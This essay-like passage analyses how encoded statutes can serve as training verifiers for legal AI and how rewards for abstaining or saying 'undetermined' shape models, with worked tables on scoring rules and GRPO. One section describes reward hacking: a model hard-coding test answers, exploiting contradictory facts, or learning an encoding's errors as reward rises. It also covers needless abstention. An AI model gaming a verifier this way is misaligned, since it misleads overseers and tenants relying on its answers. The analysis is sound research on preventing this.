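A statute's drafters can settle a question by defining the term, for instance by giving landlords 14 days to make repairs. In the United States, they have to be especially careful with crimes, because courts can strike down a criminal statute that is too vague. Public bodies can also issue guidance. China's Supreme People's Court, for example, publishes official interpretations of how to apply particular laws. A programmer can encode such guidance without making up a limit, but should record its source, because guidance from an agency may not bind a court. Courts settle further cases through their rulings.

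The training team draws whatever lines are left. *AGB-DE* responded to its annotators' disagreements by adding agreed interpretations of the vague provisions to its guidelines. A single annotator then assessed each clause in the full collection. This is reasonable for getting consistent labels, but it hides the disagreements needed to build a verifier that can answer "undetermined". The SARA tax dataset avoided the problem by editing ambiguities out of the statutes.

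A team that wants to train a model to abstain should keep the original disagreements and record the source of every limit in the encoding. If the team sets a limit itself, the limit should be far enough from the disputed cases that every lawyer the team consults accepts it.

Suppose lawyers agree that repairs are late after 120 days but disagree about many shorter delays. If the team sets the limit at 30 days, the core is too wide, and the model learns to answer "You may leave" in cases that a court could decide either way. A tenant who relies on that answer may have to pay the penalty for ending her lease. A limit of three years makes the core too narrow. The model then learns to answer that the law is unsettled even when a tenant has waited 200 days and has a clear right to leave. She may pay for legal advice she doesn't need, or stay in a home she could have left.

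Needless abstention may be harder to notice than false certainty. A court ruling can expose a confident answer as wrong, but a tenant who hears that her case is uncertain may never take it to court. If the team can't tell whether lawyers would agree about a 110-day repair, it can leave cases like that out of training. This leaves fewer examples but avoids teaching the model either mistake.

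## How does an encoded statute become a source of reward, and what if it is wrong?

A developer can get a training reward from an encoded statute in two ways. In the first, the model writes the encoding and a checker grades the code. In the second, the encoding already exists, the model answers questions about cases, and the verifier grades the answers. Only the second directly rewards the answer "undetermined" about the tenant's 25-day repair, because in the first the model writes code and never advises a tenant.

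### Grading the code

Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *NeuroNL2LTL*, built a system that grades translations in this way, though not for law. It translates ordinary language into linear temporal logic, a notation for what must happen over time, and uses the results of formal verification as rewards. Heydari and Leowald propose something similar for statutes:

1. Legal experts encode some provisions by hand, and each encoding has to pass the checker.
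2. The model reads a provision and writes a group of candidate programs for it.
3. A type checker rejects any program that applies an operation to the wrong kind of thing, such as one that compares a sum of money with a number of days.
4. The remaining programs run on a set of tests, which come from legal commentaries and worked examples. A solver also looks for inputs that break a condition that should always hold, such as "the tax owed is never negative".
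5. A program earns full marks if it passes the type check and the tests, partial credit if it passes the type check but fails the later checks, and nothing if it fails the type check.
6. GRPO makes the higher-scoring programs more likely.
7. Groups with mixed or uncertain results go to legal experts. Their corrections add to the collection of encodings and tests, and the process starts again.

A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of programs that all get the same reward, so Heydari and Leowald would discard groups in which every program passes. If every program fails, the model would try again until the results differ.

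Suppose the model writes four programs for the lease statute, and partial credit is worth 0.5. The tests include repairs that took one day or three years, but nothing in between:

| Program | Result | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves "reasonable time" as a judgment predicate | Passes | 1 | +0.90 |
| Replaces "reasonable time" with "30 days" | Passes | 1 | +0.90 |
| Writes "at least 60 days overdue" instead of "more than 60" | Fails a test at exactly 60 days | 0.5 | −0.30 |
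| Compares the rent in dollars with 60 days | Fails the type check | 0 | −1.51 |

Training encourages the program with the invented 30-day limit as much as the one that leaves the question open. The tests could even favour the invented limit. If a commentary reports that a court found a 35-day repair too slow, the program with the limit gets that case right, but the other program, which uses a judgment predicate, returns no answer unless the test also supplies a value for the predicate.

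The three levels of credit therefore measure the quality of the code, not whether the law leaves the question open. A developer could change this by adding tests whose expected result is "undetermined", such as the 25-day repair. The program with the 30-day limit would fail them. Heydari and Leowald include no such tests. They also have not benchmarked the pipeline, so nobody knows how often a model trained this way would invent a limit.

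A fuller version of their reward also depends on a *back-translation*, which turns the program back into ordinary language for comparison with the statute. This could expose the invented limit, since "30 days" would appear where the statute has "a reasonable time". It would help only if the comparison counted the difference as an error rather than a harmless clarification.

### Grading the answers

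When the verifier grades answers, the developer finishes the encoding before training starts and then needs many cases with known verdicts. The SARA tax dataset has only 376, because people wrote each one by hand. An encoding can help generate many more.

Servantez, Lawsky and colleagues (2026), in *OpenExempt*, did this for American bankruptcy law. People who file for bankruptcy can keep some of their property from creditors, up to limits that vary by state. One exemption protects up to $4,450 in a motor vehicle, for example, so the owner of a $6,000 car would need another exemption to cover the remaining $1,550. Experts encoded the federal exemptions and those of five states. They also labelled more than 500 possessions with the exemptions that apply to each. To produce a case, the system:

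1. chooses the debtor's marital status, filing date, past homes and possessions;
2. describes them in sentences built from templates, which a legal professional has checked;
3. searches the lawful ways of assigning exemptions to possessions for the one that leaves the least to creditors.

The last step supplies the correct answer. The experts label each possession only once, and the system can reuse it in any number of cases. Servantez and colleagues use templates because a language model that wrote the descriptions freely might change a fact that matters, making the computed answer wrong.

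OpenExempt was built to test models, but a developer could also train on cases like these. The system can make a case harder by adding possessions or past homes. This is useful for GRPO, which needs questions the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. None of the 13 models in the study, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored above 0.63 out of 1 on any task in the advanced set. Newer models may do much better.

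However, OpenExempt leaves out the cases that need a third verdict. Servantez and colleagues excluded provisions with subjective standards, such as those that protect only "reasonably necessary" items, and edited the remaining statutes to remove ambiguity. They acknowledge that the result does not reflect the ambiguity common in legal practice.

A developer could add open cases by treating a disputed repair in the way OpenExempt treats a possession. Lawyers would consider the repair once, with all its circumstances, and confirm that a competent colleague could defend either answer. The system would then combine it with different facts about notice and rent:

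| Notice | Rent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Under 24 hours | Not overdue | True |
| Under 24 hours | More than 60 days overdue | False |
| 24 hours or more | More than 60 days overdue | False |
| 24 hours or more | Not overdue | Undetermined |

Fifty disputed repairs would produce 200 cases, of which 50 are undetermined. Each disputed repair appears in three determinate cases and one undetermined case, so a model that abstains whenever it reads about a slow repair would be wrong three times out of four. Leaving out the sentence about the rent would produce cases with a missing fact. The developer should also include repairs that were clearly late or clearly timely, so that the model learns to judge the delay.

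This works only if the added facts do not affect the disputed question. If a tenant's rent is 40 days overdue, for instance, her landlord might argue that he could not afford a plumber. Lawyers who thought it was arguable whether the delay was reasonable when the rent was up to date might now think it was reasonable, so they would have to assess that combination of facts separately.

A generator can also show whether a model has memorised its answers. In *Reasoners or Translators?*, Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could pick out the original wording of SARA cases from a list of paraphrases. After a correction for guessing, the lowest estimate of contamination was 90.5% for Gemini 3 Pro and 24.5% for the older GPT-4o. They then changed numbers in the statutes and the cases, and reran the encoding to get new answers. When both had new numbers, GPT-5's accuracy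 on yes-or-no questions that involve arithmetic fell from 98% to 73%.

Memorisation may not explain all of this fall, because the false statements in the new questions give a tax figure only 1% to 5% away from the correct one, which may make them harder to reject. Still, a developer could use the same method after training. If the lease statute's limit changes from 60 days to 45 and the model still answers as if it were 60, it has learned the old answers instead of how to apply the statute it is given.

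### When the encoding is wrong

The *specification gap* is the difference in meaning between a law and its encoding. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) defines two terms that help describe it. A formal translation is *sound* if it allows only what the user intended, and *complete* if it allows everything the user intended.

In the previous section's example, lawyers agree that repairs are late after 120 days. A three-year limit is a sound but incomplete rule for identifying those repairs, and a 30-day limit is a complete but unsound one.

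The paper also points out that no program can check a translation against the intended meaning, because only the user knows that meaning. Checking the translation of a statute is even harder, because there is no single user to ask.

Even tax law that looks precise can require the encoder to choose between readings. Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency*, examine section 121 of the US tax code, the home-sale exemption that Merigoux and colleagues used to introduce Catala. In their example, a man has owned and lived in his house since 1996. He marries in January 1999, his wife moves in, and they sell the house a year later because her job has moved. They must apply one of two limits, "whichever is applicable", but the statute doesn't make clear which one that is. The couple can exempt $500,000 on one reading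 and $375,000 on the other.

Tax regulations have since settled the question by adding the spouses' separate limits together, which gives $375,000. But someone who encoded the statute without reading the regulations might well have chosen $500,000. A verifier built on that encoding would reward the wrong figure and give no reward to a model that noticed the problem.

An encoder who silently turns "reasonable time" into "within 30 days" causes a similar problem, which does more damage than ordinary labelling mistakes. Suppose 100 training cases are open under the lease statute, 30 about heating and 70 about other repairs. The encoder has written a 30-day limit for heating and left the other repairs open. The verifier therefore returns true or false in the 30 heating cases, where it should return "undetermined". An answer earns 1 if it matches the verifier's verdict and 0 otherwise.

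For comparison, suppose another verifier has no such limit but gives wrong answers in a random 30 of the same 100 cases. Half of those wrong answers are "true" and half are "false".

| What the model does | Total reward with the 30-day limit | Expected reward with random mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Abstains in all 100 cases | 70 | 70 |
| Applies the 30-day limit to heating and abstains in the rest | 100 | 53.5 |

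Random mistakes lower the reward, but abstaining still earns the most. The 30-day limit changes which behaviour earns the most, because a model can learn a consistent error just as it learns a real rule. This would hold even if the limit affected only one of the 100 cases, since abstaining everywhere would earn 99 and applying the limit would earn 100.

Heydari and Leowald accept that a wrong encoding leads to wrong conclusions, but argue that existing legal AI has bigger problems, because an ordinary language model also has to interpret the law correctly and may hallucinate or miscalculate as well. This seems right about a single answer. In training, however, a wrong encoding repeats the same error in every case it covers, and the model learns to repeat it.

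They suggest three ways to narrow the gap. One is to test the encoding against worked examples from legal commentary, which would catch the 30-day limit only if the examples included a disputed repair. Another is to have a program generate hundreds of thousands of test inputs. These would probably include repairs of 30 and 31 days, but someone would still have to know that both cases are open.

The third suggestion seems the most useful here. The encoder writes the code next to the statute's text, and legal experts review the two together, paragraph by paragraph. A lawyer who sees "30" in the code beside a sentence that contains no number would likely ask where it came from. A simple program could help by listing every number in the encoding that has no recorded source in a statute, regulation or ruling.

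### How accurate are machine translations?

If a language model writes the encoding, its accuracy determines how much of this review is necessary. Heydari and Leowald treat the feasibility of translating law into code as established, citing *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs* (Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger, 2025). In that study, GPT-4.1 wrote Catala code for provisions of French law on taxes and benefits, given definitions that human programmers had already written. With 16 examples in the prompt, 88.8% of the programs had valid syntax, compared with 2.2% with no examples.

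Valid syntax only means that a program follows the grammar of the language. A program that ends the lease after 30 days and one that ends it after 300 could both have valid syntax. Lorenzo and colleagues also measured how closely the generated code resembled code by human experts, but resemblance is a poor guide to legal correctness. In one example, the program lost marks for saying "up to 30 April" where the expert had written "before 1 May", although the two mean the same. In another, the program looked almost identical to the expert's but contained an invented end date.

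The study did not run the programs on test cases, because the available tests were scarce and applied only to whole programs. Lorenzo and colleagues do not claim that the code can be used unchecked. They also note that Catala requires the programmer to choose one interpretation, so even perfect agreement with the expert would not show that the law was settled.

In *Law and Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) report much better results with newer models, and they did run the programs. They translated US tax forms and their instructions into code, with a separate function for each box. The system compared the code's value for every box with the expected value on a few sample tax returns, and a language model rewrote the functions that were wrong. Han and colleagues then tested the programs on returns that accountants had written and the system had not seen. For the 2024 tax year, the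 programs by GPT-6 got all 51 returns right, both before and after the corrections. For 2025, the corrections raised the share of correct returns from 95% to 100%.

Han and colleagues chose forms rather than statutes because form instructions are written for ordinary taxpayers and need much less interpretation. Their results therefore suggest that current models can translate precise rules very well, but do not show how the models would handle a vague term such as "reasonable time".

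Test returns can also miss errors. The 51 returns reached only 73% of the branches in the 2024 programs, so a mistake in any other branch would not have lowered the score. A stricter check took 50 of the functions written by Claude Opus 5.5 and searched for either a proof that each one always agrees with its reference version or an input on which the two differ. It found proofs for 43. In six of the remaining seven cases, the generated function was wrong. In the last, the mistake was in the reference, which gave some widowed taxpayers a benefit of $400,000 instead of $200,000, so a verifier that used it would have marked correct answers as wrong.

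Kordjamshidi and colleagues tested a different kind of translation, in which models turned descriptions of cases into Prolog and used statutes that human experts had encoded. This helped most with arithmetic. GPT-4o calculated the right tax in 10% of cases by itself and in 82% when it translated the case and left the calculation to Prolog. For yes-or-no questions without arithmetic, such as whether someone counts as a dependant, translation lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 90% to 81%. So translating a case can introduce errors even when the encoded statute is right. A developer who generates cases from the encoding avoids this step, because the facts are already in formal form.

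AWS's verifier translates the same text repeatedly and compares the results, which can catch some of these errors. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes this method, and Heydari and Leowald cite it as having achieved 99% soundness outside law. That figure measures how reliable the system's approvals are, not whether the rules behind them are legally correct.

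*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett) instead uses a round trip, tested on Texas's transport code and its parks and wildlife code. A language model translates a provision into logic, then back into English, then into logic again, and a formal tool checks whether the two logical versions are equivalent. If they differ, the system tries to find and repair the step that went wrong. This can catch many slips, but it could easily miss an invented limit. If the first translation contains "30 days", the English version and the second translation will probably contain it too. To catch this error, someone has to compare the English version with the original statute.

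### Can a model game a deterministic verifier?

Heydari and Leowald argue that training against a sound, deterministic verifier "cannot reward an output that the verifier cannot certify", and that the reward is therefore "non-gameable in the relevant sense". This is partly right, because a solver gives the same result for the same formal input, however persuasive the surrounding text is. A language model acting as a judge might give a higher score to an answer that sounds confident or flatters the reader.

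But the solver certifies only that an answer follows from the encoding, or that a program passes the checks, so training can reward answers that satisfy the verifier but are wrong about the law. The citation experiment in the first section had a similar result, since the statutes the model kept repeating were real.

One way a model that writes encodings could do this is to write a program that stores the answers to the tests. If a test has a tenant whose rent is 75 days overdue, the line "if the rent is exactly 75 days overdue, the tenant may not leave" passes it without encoding the statute. Hiding the tests from the model and changing them from time to time would make this much harder, and so would Heydari and Leowald's check that the code follows the statute's structure.

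Mistakes can also get through without any attempt to cheat. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) gives an example where a translation has "less than" and the reference has "greater than". Neither version contains a contradiction, so a solver that checks only for contradictions accepts both. The paper's remedy is a trained reward model that scores the translation against the original text. This could catch many such errors, but DeepSeek avoided this kind of grader because models learn to exploit it. The same concern applies to the back-translation in Heydari and Leowald's reward if a language model makes the comparison.

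If the model translates the facts of a case, it can exploit contradictions, because in ordinary logic anything follows from one. A model that records the rent as both paid and 75 days overdue could "prove" that the tenant may leave. The verifier can prevent this by first checking that the facts are consistent, or by using the solver to test both the claim and its negation, as in the third section.

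A model that only answers questions cannot change the encoding or the facts, but it can still learn the encoding's mistakes, as the model in the calculation above learned the 30-day limit. The developer would not notice the problem from the reward alone, because the score rises as the model learns the error.

The developer therefore needs some cases whose labels do not come from the encoding. Lawyers could answer a few hundred questions, including disputed ones, and the developer would keep these out of training. If the model's reward keeps rising while its agreement with the lawyers falls, the model is probably learning a mistake in the encoding. The developer could then look for the mistake by examining the cases where the model and the lawyers disagree.

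## What score should an abstention earn?

A developer with a sound encoding still has to decide how many points each answer earns. In most of the calculations so far, an answer earned 1 if it matched the verdict and 0 otherwise, so a wrong "yes" scored the same as a needless "undetermined". Other scoring rules can reward a model for abstaining when it could have answered, or for guessing when it should have abstained.

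### Ordinary abstention

It is easiest to start with questions that all have a right answer, such as whether the tenant in case 1 may leave when her rent is 75 days overdue. The model can answer or say "I don't know". A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one loses *c*, and "I don't know" earns *r*. If the model's probability of being right is *p*, answering earns on average

$$p - c(1-p)$$

Answering is the better choice when this is more than *r*, which rearranges to

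$$p > \frac{r + c}{1 + c}$$

If a wrong answer loses 1 and "I don't know" earns 0, the confidence threshold is 0.5, so a model that is 70% sure about case 1 should answer. If a wrong answer loses 4, the threshold is 0.8 and the same model should abstain. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses this penalty of 4 to score assistants that look up answers in a collection of documents, so that they answer only when they are at least 80% sure.

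*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) credits the *r* = 0 version of this result to a 1970 paper by Chow. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses the opposite version, in which wrong answers lose nothing and abstaining earns *r*. The threshold is then *r*. The paper interprets *r* as the value of passing the question to a human expert or a stronger model. If a legal-aid lawyer would get such cases right 90% of the time, and 0.2 points are deducted for her time, *r* is 0.7, and the model should pass her any case in which it is less than 70% sure.

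Most tests of language models give 0 for a wrong answer and 0 for "I don't know". The threshold is then 0, and even a wild guess is worth making. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is a large part of why models make things up. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked give no credit for "I don't know". They propose choosing the threshold *t* first and then setting the penalty for a wrong answer at

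$$c = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

With *r* = 0, substituting this penalty into the formula gives a threshold of *t*. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 0.5, 3 for 0.75, and 9 for 0.9. The 2025 paper gives 2 for 0.75, which seems to be a slip. Kalai and colleagues also want each question to include its penalty, because a model can't adjust to a penalty it isn't given.

Models that are told the penalty for a wrong answer may still abstain too rarely. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 factual questions and told them how their answers would be scored. The models abstained more often at higher thresholds, but not often enough. With scoring equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, all four would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" every time. Newer models may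 be less overconfident.

The same threshold can come from quite different numbers. All of these give 0.9:

| Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 |

Dividing every score in the first row by 10 gives the second row, and adding 0.9 to each score in the second row gives the third. Neither step changes which choice earns more. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) rescale scores this way because the penalty *t*/(1 − *t*) grows without limit as *t* approaches 1. At a threshold of 0.99 the penalty is 99, and a few such questions can dominate training. They trained a single model to follow whatever target the user writes in the prompt. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions on which the model abstained rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the rest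 rose from about 68% to 81%, still well short of 90%.

Training may not produce the policy that the formula identifies as best. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) gives a response a reward of 1 if nothing in it contradicts the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns as much as a correct answer. The threshold is therefore 1, and by the formula a model never gains by answering. The training objective also penalizes drifting away from the original model, and Chen and colleagues rely on this penalty to preserve the model's correct answers. The share of short questions that their model answered wrongly fell from 60.6% to 27.6%, and it mostly kept its accuracy.

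The reward for abstaining can also vary with the difficulty of the question. In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that scores of 1, 0 and −1 fix the threshold at 0.5. They derive an abstention reward of 1 − 2*p*, where *p* is the share of the model's own attempts at that question that succeed. The threshold stays at 0.5, because answering earns 2*p* − 1 on average, which equals the abstention reward when *p* is 0.5. But the gap between the rewards for answering and abstaining doubles, so the model loses more by abstaining on an easy question.

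This reward is a problem for a legal verifier because it depends on the model's ability and not on the law. A model that usually gets case 1 wrong would earn a positive reward for abstaining on it, even though the case is determinate.

### When "undetermined" can be wrong

All of these rules treat abstention as a report that the model doesn't know. A verifier with three verdicts can also score the claim that the law is open. To keep things simple, assume that every case states all the relevant facts, so that "undetermined" always means that the law is open. If *d* is the penalty for wrongly saying so, the scores are:

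| Model's answer | Verdict: true | Verdict: false | Verdict: undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 1 | −*c* | −*c* |
| "No" | −*c* | 1 | −*c* |
| "The law leaves this open" | −*d* | −*d* | 1 |
| "I cannot tell" | *r* | *r* | *r* |

The verifier cannot check "I cannot tell", so that answer earns the same score whatever the verdict. Without this row, an uncertain model would have to make one of three claims about the law, probably the one with the smallest penalty.

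The penalty *d* must be large enough that a model can't profit by calling every case open. If a share *u* of the training cases are open, a model that always says "the law leaves this open" earns on average

$$u - (1-u)d$$

This is positive unless *d* is at least *u*/(1 − *u*):

| Share of open cases | Smallest safe penalty |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 |
| 25% | 0.33 |
| 40% | 0.67 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 80% | 4 |

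If *r* is 0, then by the earlier formula a model should say "the law leaves this open" rather than "I cannot tell" when the probability it assigns to that verdict exceeds *d*/(1 + *d*). The smallest safe penalty sets this threshold at *u*, so a model given only the frequency of open cases should gain nothing by calling a case open.

The test also applies to any group of cases that a model can easily recognise. If 80% of the cases that mention a slow repair are open, a penalty of 1 passes the test for the whole collection but not for that group, and the model can earn points there by abstaining without reading the rest of the case. The previous section's method of generating cases addresses this better than a larger penalty would, because only a quarter of its cases with a disputed repair are open.

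Passing this test does not prevent hedging in individual cases. Take a tenant who gave her landlord a proper chance to fix the heating and waited 60 days. A model thinks the verdict is true with probability 0.6, false with probability 0.1 and undetermined with probability 0.3. The developer is more worried about flat wrong answers than about needless caution, and sets *c* at 2 and *d* at 0.5. Here are the average scores, next to those with both penalties at 1:

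| Answer | *c* = 2, *d* = 0.5 | *c* = 1, *d* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.6 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2 | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 |
| "No" | 0.1 − 0.9 × 2 = −1.7 | 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 |
| "The law leaves this open" | 0.3 − 0.7 × 0.5 = −0.05 | 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 |

With the unequal penalties, the model answers "the law leaves this open" because that answer has a better expected score than "yes", even though the model assigns it half the probability. With equal penalties, the model answers "yes".

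If "I cannot tell" earns 0 points, the model would choose it in the first column, where the other answers lose 0.2 and 0.05. The tenant still doesn't get a yes, but at least the model doesn't make a claim about the law that it thinks is 70% likely to be wrong. In the second column, the model would still answer "yes".

If both penalties equal *c*, each of the three claims earns, on average, (1 + *c*) times its probability, minus *c*. The most probable verdict therefore always scores best of the three, and the size of the penalty affects only when the model should say "I cannot tell". A developer can extend the rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed by setting both penalties at *t*/(1 − *t*) and giving 0 for "I cannot tell". The model should then state the most probable verdict if its probability exceeds *t*, and otherwise say "I cannot tell", as the model in the example would with *t* at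 0.75.

### Scoring stated probabilities

A single answer leaves out much of what the model has worked out, so the developer could instead ask for a probability for each of the three verdicts and score all three. The *Brier score*, which comes from weather forecasting, adds up the squared differences between these probabilities and the actual result, counted as 1 for the verdict the verifier returns and 0 for the other two. Lower scores are better, from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete confidence in the wrong verdict.

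For the model that states 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3:

| Actual verdict | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| True | (0.6 − 1)² + 0.1² + 0.3² | 0.26 |
| False | 0.6² + (0.1 − 1)² + 0.3² | 1.26 |
| Undetermined | 0.6² + 0.1² + (0.3 − 1)² | 0.86 |

If those probabilities are what the model believes, it expects an average score of 0.54. Shifting its statement towards caution, say to 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, raises the expected score to 0.86. Claiming certainty that the law is open raises it to 1.40, and claiming certainty that the answer is yes raises it to 0.80. If *p* stands for what the model believes and *q* for what it states, the expected score is

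$$1 - \sum_k p_k^2 + \sum_k (q_k - p_k)^2$$

Only the last sum depends on the probabilities the model states, and it is smallest when they match what the model believes. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property *proper*. The rule needs no tuned penalty for needless abstention, because a model that moves probability to "undetermined" without believing it always worsens its expected score.

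The three numbers can also distinguish uncertainty about the law's answer from confidence that the law doesn't settle the question. A model would report the first as 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the second as 0, 0 and 1. A single confidence figure of 50% could mean either.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested a simpler version outside law. Their model gives one answer and one confidence figure *q*. It earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus a Brier term:

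$$\text{reward} = \text{correct} - (q - \text{correct})^2$$

A model does best by giving its most probable answer and reporting its confidence truthfully. If that answer has probability *p* of being right, it earns *p*² on average. A model that gives an answer it knows is wrong and states a confidence of zero is perfectly accurate about its confidence, but it earns 0. This is less than *p*² whenever *p* is above zero.

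This does not work with every proper scoring rule. Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. An honest answer with a 20% chance of being right then earns about −0.30 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. When Damani and colleagues tried the logarithmic rule on an artificial guessing game, the model nearly always gave an invalid answer with zero confidence, and its accuracy was 0, compared with 34.4% with the Brier term.

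For the main experiment, they trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. The comparison was with a model trained only on correctness:

| Result | Correctness reward only | With the Brier term |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, same kind of question | 63.0% | 62.1% |
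| Calibration error, same kind of question | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Calibration error, six other collections | 0.46 | 0.21 |

*Calibration error* is the average gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. The Brier term nearly eliminated this gap on familiar questions, with little loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar questions, the gap was still about 21 percentage points. A developer who trains on template-written leases should therefore recheck the model's probabilities on real tenants' descriptions.

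The reward seems to matter more than instructions to be careful. When Damani and colleagues merely prompted the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty, its error on familiar questions fell from 0.37 to 0.34.

Low calibration error is also not enough. If 30% of training cases are true, 30% false and 40% open, a model that states those three figures for every tenant has no calibration error, but it is useless. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reports how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Damani and colleagues' model scored 0.69 on this measure for familiar questions, so it still often gave a wrong answer higher confidence than a right one. The correctness-only model scored 0.50.

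Extending their reward to three verdicts looks straightforward, although nobody seems to have tried it on law. They note that a full set of probabilities is impractical when there are many possible answers, but here there are only three. The model would give an answer and a probability for each verdict. Its reward would be 1 if the answer matched the verifier's verdict and 0 otherwise, minus the Brier score of the three probabilities. The model could not improve its Brier score by answering wrongly on purpose, because the verifier's verdict doesn't depend on the model's answer.

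### Choosing between the scores

| Scoring rule | Is honesty the best policy? | If open cases become more or less common | If some mistakes do more harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kind of abstention | Partly: the model cannot say that the law is open | Same threshold | One penalty covers every mistake |
| Three verdicts, unequal penalties | Not always | The penalty for "open" may need to change | Penalties can reflect it |
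| Three verdicts, equal penalties | Yes | Both penalties may need to change | Not reflected |
| Brier score on three probabilities | Yes | Same rule, but the probabilities need correcting | Handled after training |

Honesty here means reporting the probabilities the model actually assigns to the verifier's answers, so a model can earn a perfect Brier score even when the verifier's encoding misstates the law.

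Training collections will often have a much larger share of open cases than clients bring. If 40% of training cases are open but only 5% of clients' cases are, a model will call too many clients' cases open. A developer can correct for this if the model states probabilities. When true and false are equally common in both settings, the developer multiplies the probabilities of true and false by 0.475/0.3 and the probability of open by 0.05/0.4, then rescales all three to add up to 1. The forecast of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 becomes roughly 0.83, 0.14 and 0.03. This assumes that each kind of case in practice resembles the same kind in training. If the model gives only a label, the developer can't make this correction and may have to retrain the model.

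Unequal harms are the best argument for unequal penalties. A tenant who wrongly hears that she may leave could owe her landlord a lot of money, while one who needlessly hears that the law is open may only waste a lawyer's fee. With these invented costs, the forecast of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 leads to the averages in the last column:

| Advice | If true | If false | If undetermined | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
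| "You may leave" | $0 | $1,000 | $500 | $250 |
| "You may not leave" | $400 | $0 | $200 | $300 |
| "See a lawyer first" | $100 | $100 | $100 | $100 |

Sending the tenant to a lawyer is clearly right, even though the most probable verdict is "true". But a researcher who is sorting a thousand old leases, and for whom every labelling error is equally bad, should use the same forecast to record this lease as "true". A model trained on penalties that suit the tenant would mark many of the researcher's leases "open" even when it gave another verdict a higher probability.

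This is a good reason to train the forecast and choose the action later. Che and colleagues recommend the same separation for ordinary abstention. Their model always reports its confidence. In training, it earns a proper score plus a reward for correctness, and it abstains only in use, when its confidence falls below a threshold. They also recommend the separation because training directly on error penalties can push a model towards refusing everything.

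Someone still has to estimate the costs. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to match penalties to real harms, because the harms vary with the problem, the application and the users. That seems right for a general benchmark, but a tenants' advice service knows far more about its clients and can revise its estimate of a lawyer's fee without retraining the model.

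## What happens to a model trained on such scores?

The calculations in the previous section assume that a model gives the answer with the best average score. GRPO instead samples a few answers, compares their scores and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A score that is right under that assumption can therefore still produce a model that abstains on everything, or one that never abstains.

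### One group of eight

Take ordinary abstention, where every question has an answer. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0, so the model should abstain when it is less than 50% sure. Suppose GRPO samples eight answers to a hard question, and six are wrong and two are abstentions. The mean reward is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each abstention gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong answer about −0.58, so abstention becomes more likely. Here is the same calculation for some other groups:

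| Eight sampled answers | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 wrong, 2 abstentions | – | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| 2 correct, 4 wrong, 2 abstentions | +1.51 | −0.90 | +0.30 |
| 4 correct, 2 wrong, 2 abstentions | +0.90 | −1.51 | −0.30 |
| 8 abstentions | – | – | 0 |

Abstention gains when wrong answers outnumber correct ones and loses when they don't, which matches the 50% threshold. Once all eight answers are abstentions, as in the last row, the rewards are equal and every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing more from that question, even if it could have learned to answer it.

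Dividing by the standard deviation causes another problem. When a group contains only two different rewards, the advantages depend on how many responses earned each reward, not on the gap between the rewards. If "I don't know" earned −0.99 instead of 0, the two abstentions in the first row would still get 1.73. Che and colleagues show that this can cancel the developer's choice of penalty. If seven responses abstain and one gives a wrong answer, the wrong answer gets −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 9. A developer might set the penalty at 9 so that the model answers only when it is at least 90% sure. But once the model answers so rarely that most groups contain at most one answer, training enforces a threshold of 50%.

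### How ordinary training removes abstention

Most reinforcement training gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, every advantage is zero. If it also contains a correct answer, abstentions get the same negative advantage as wrong answers, as in the first section's example. This scoring therefore never reinforces abstention.

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) measured the effect by training four small models on about 40,000 competition maths problems and testing them on problems that have no answer. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models refused at most 1% of them after training.

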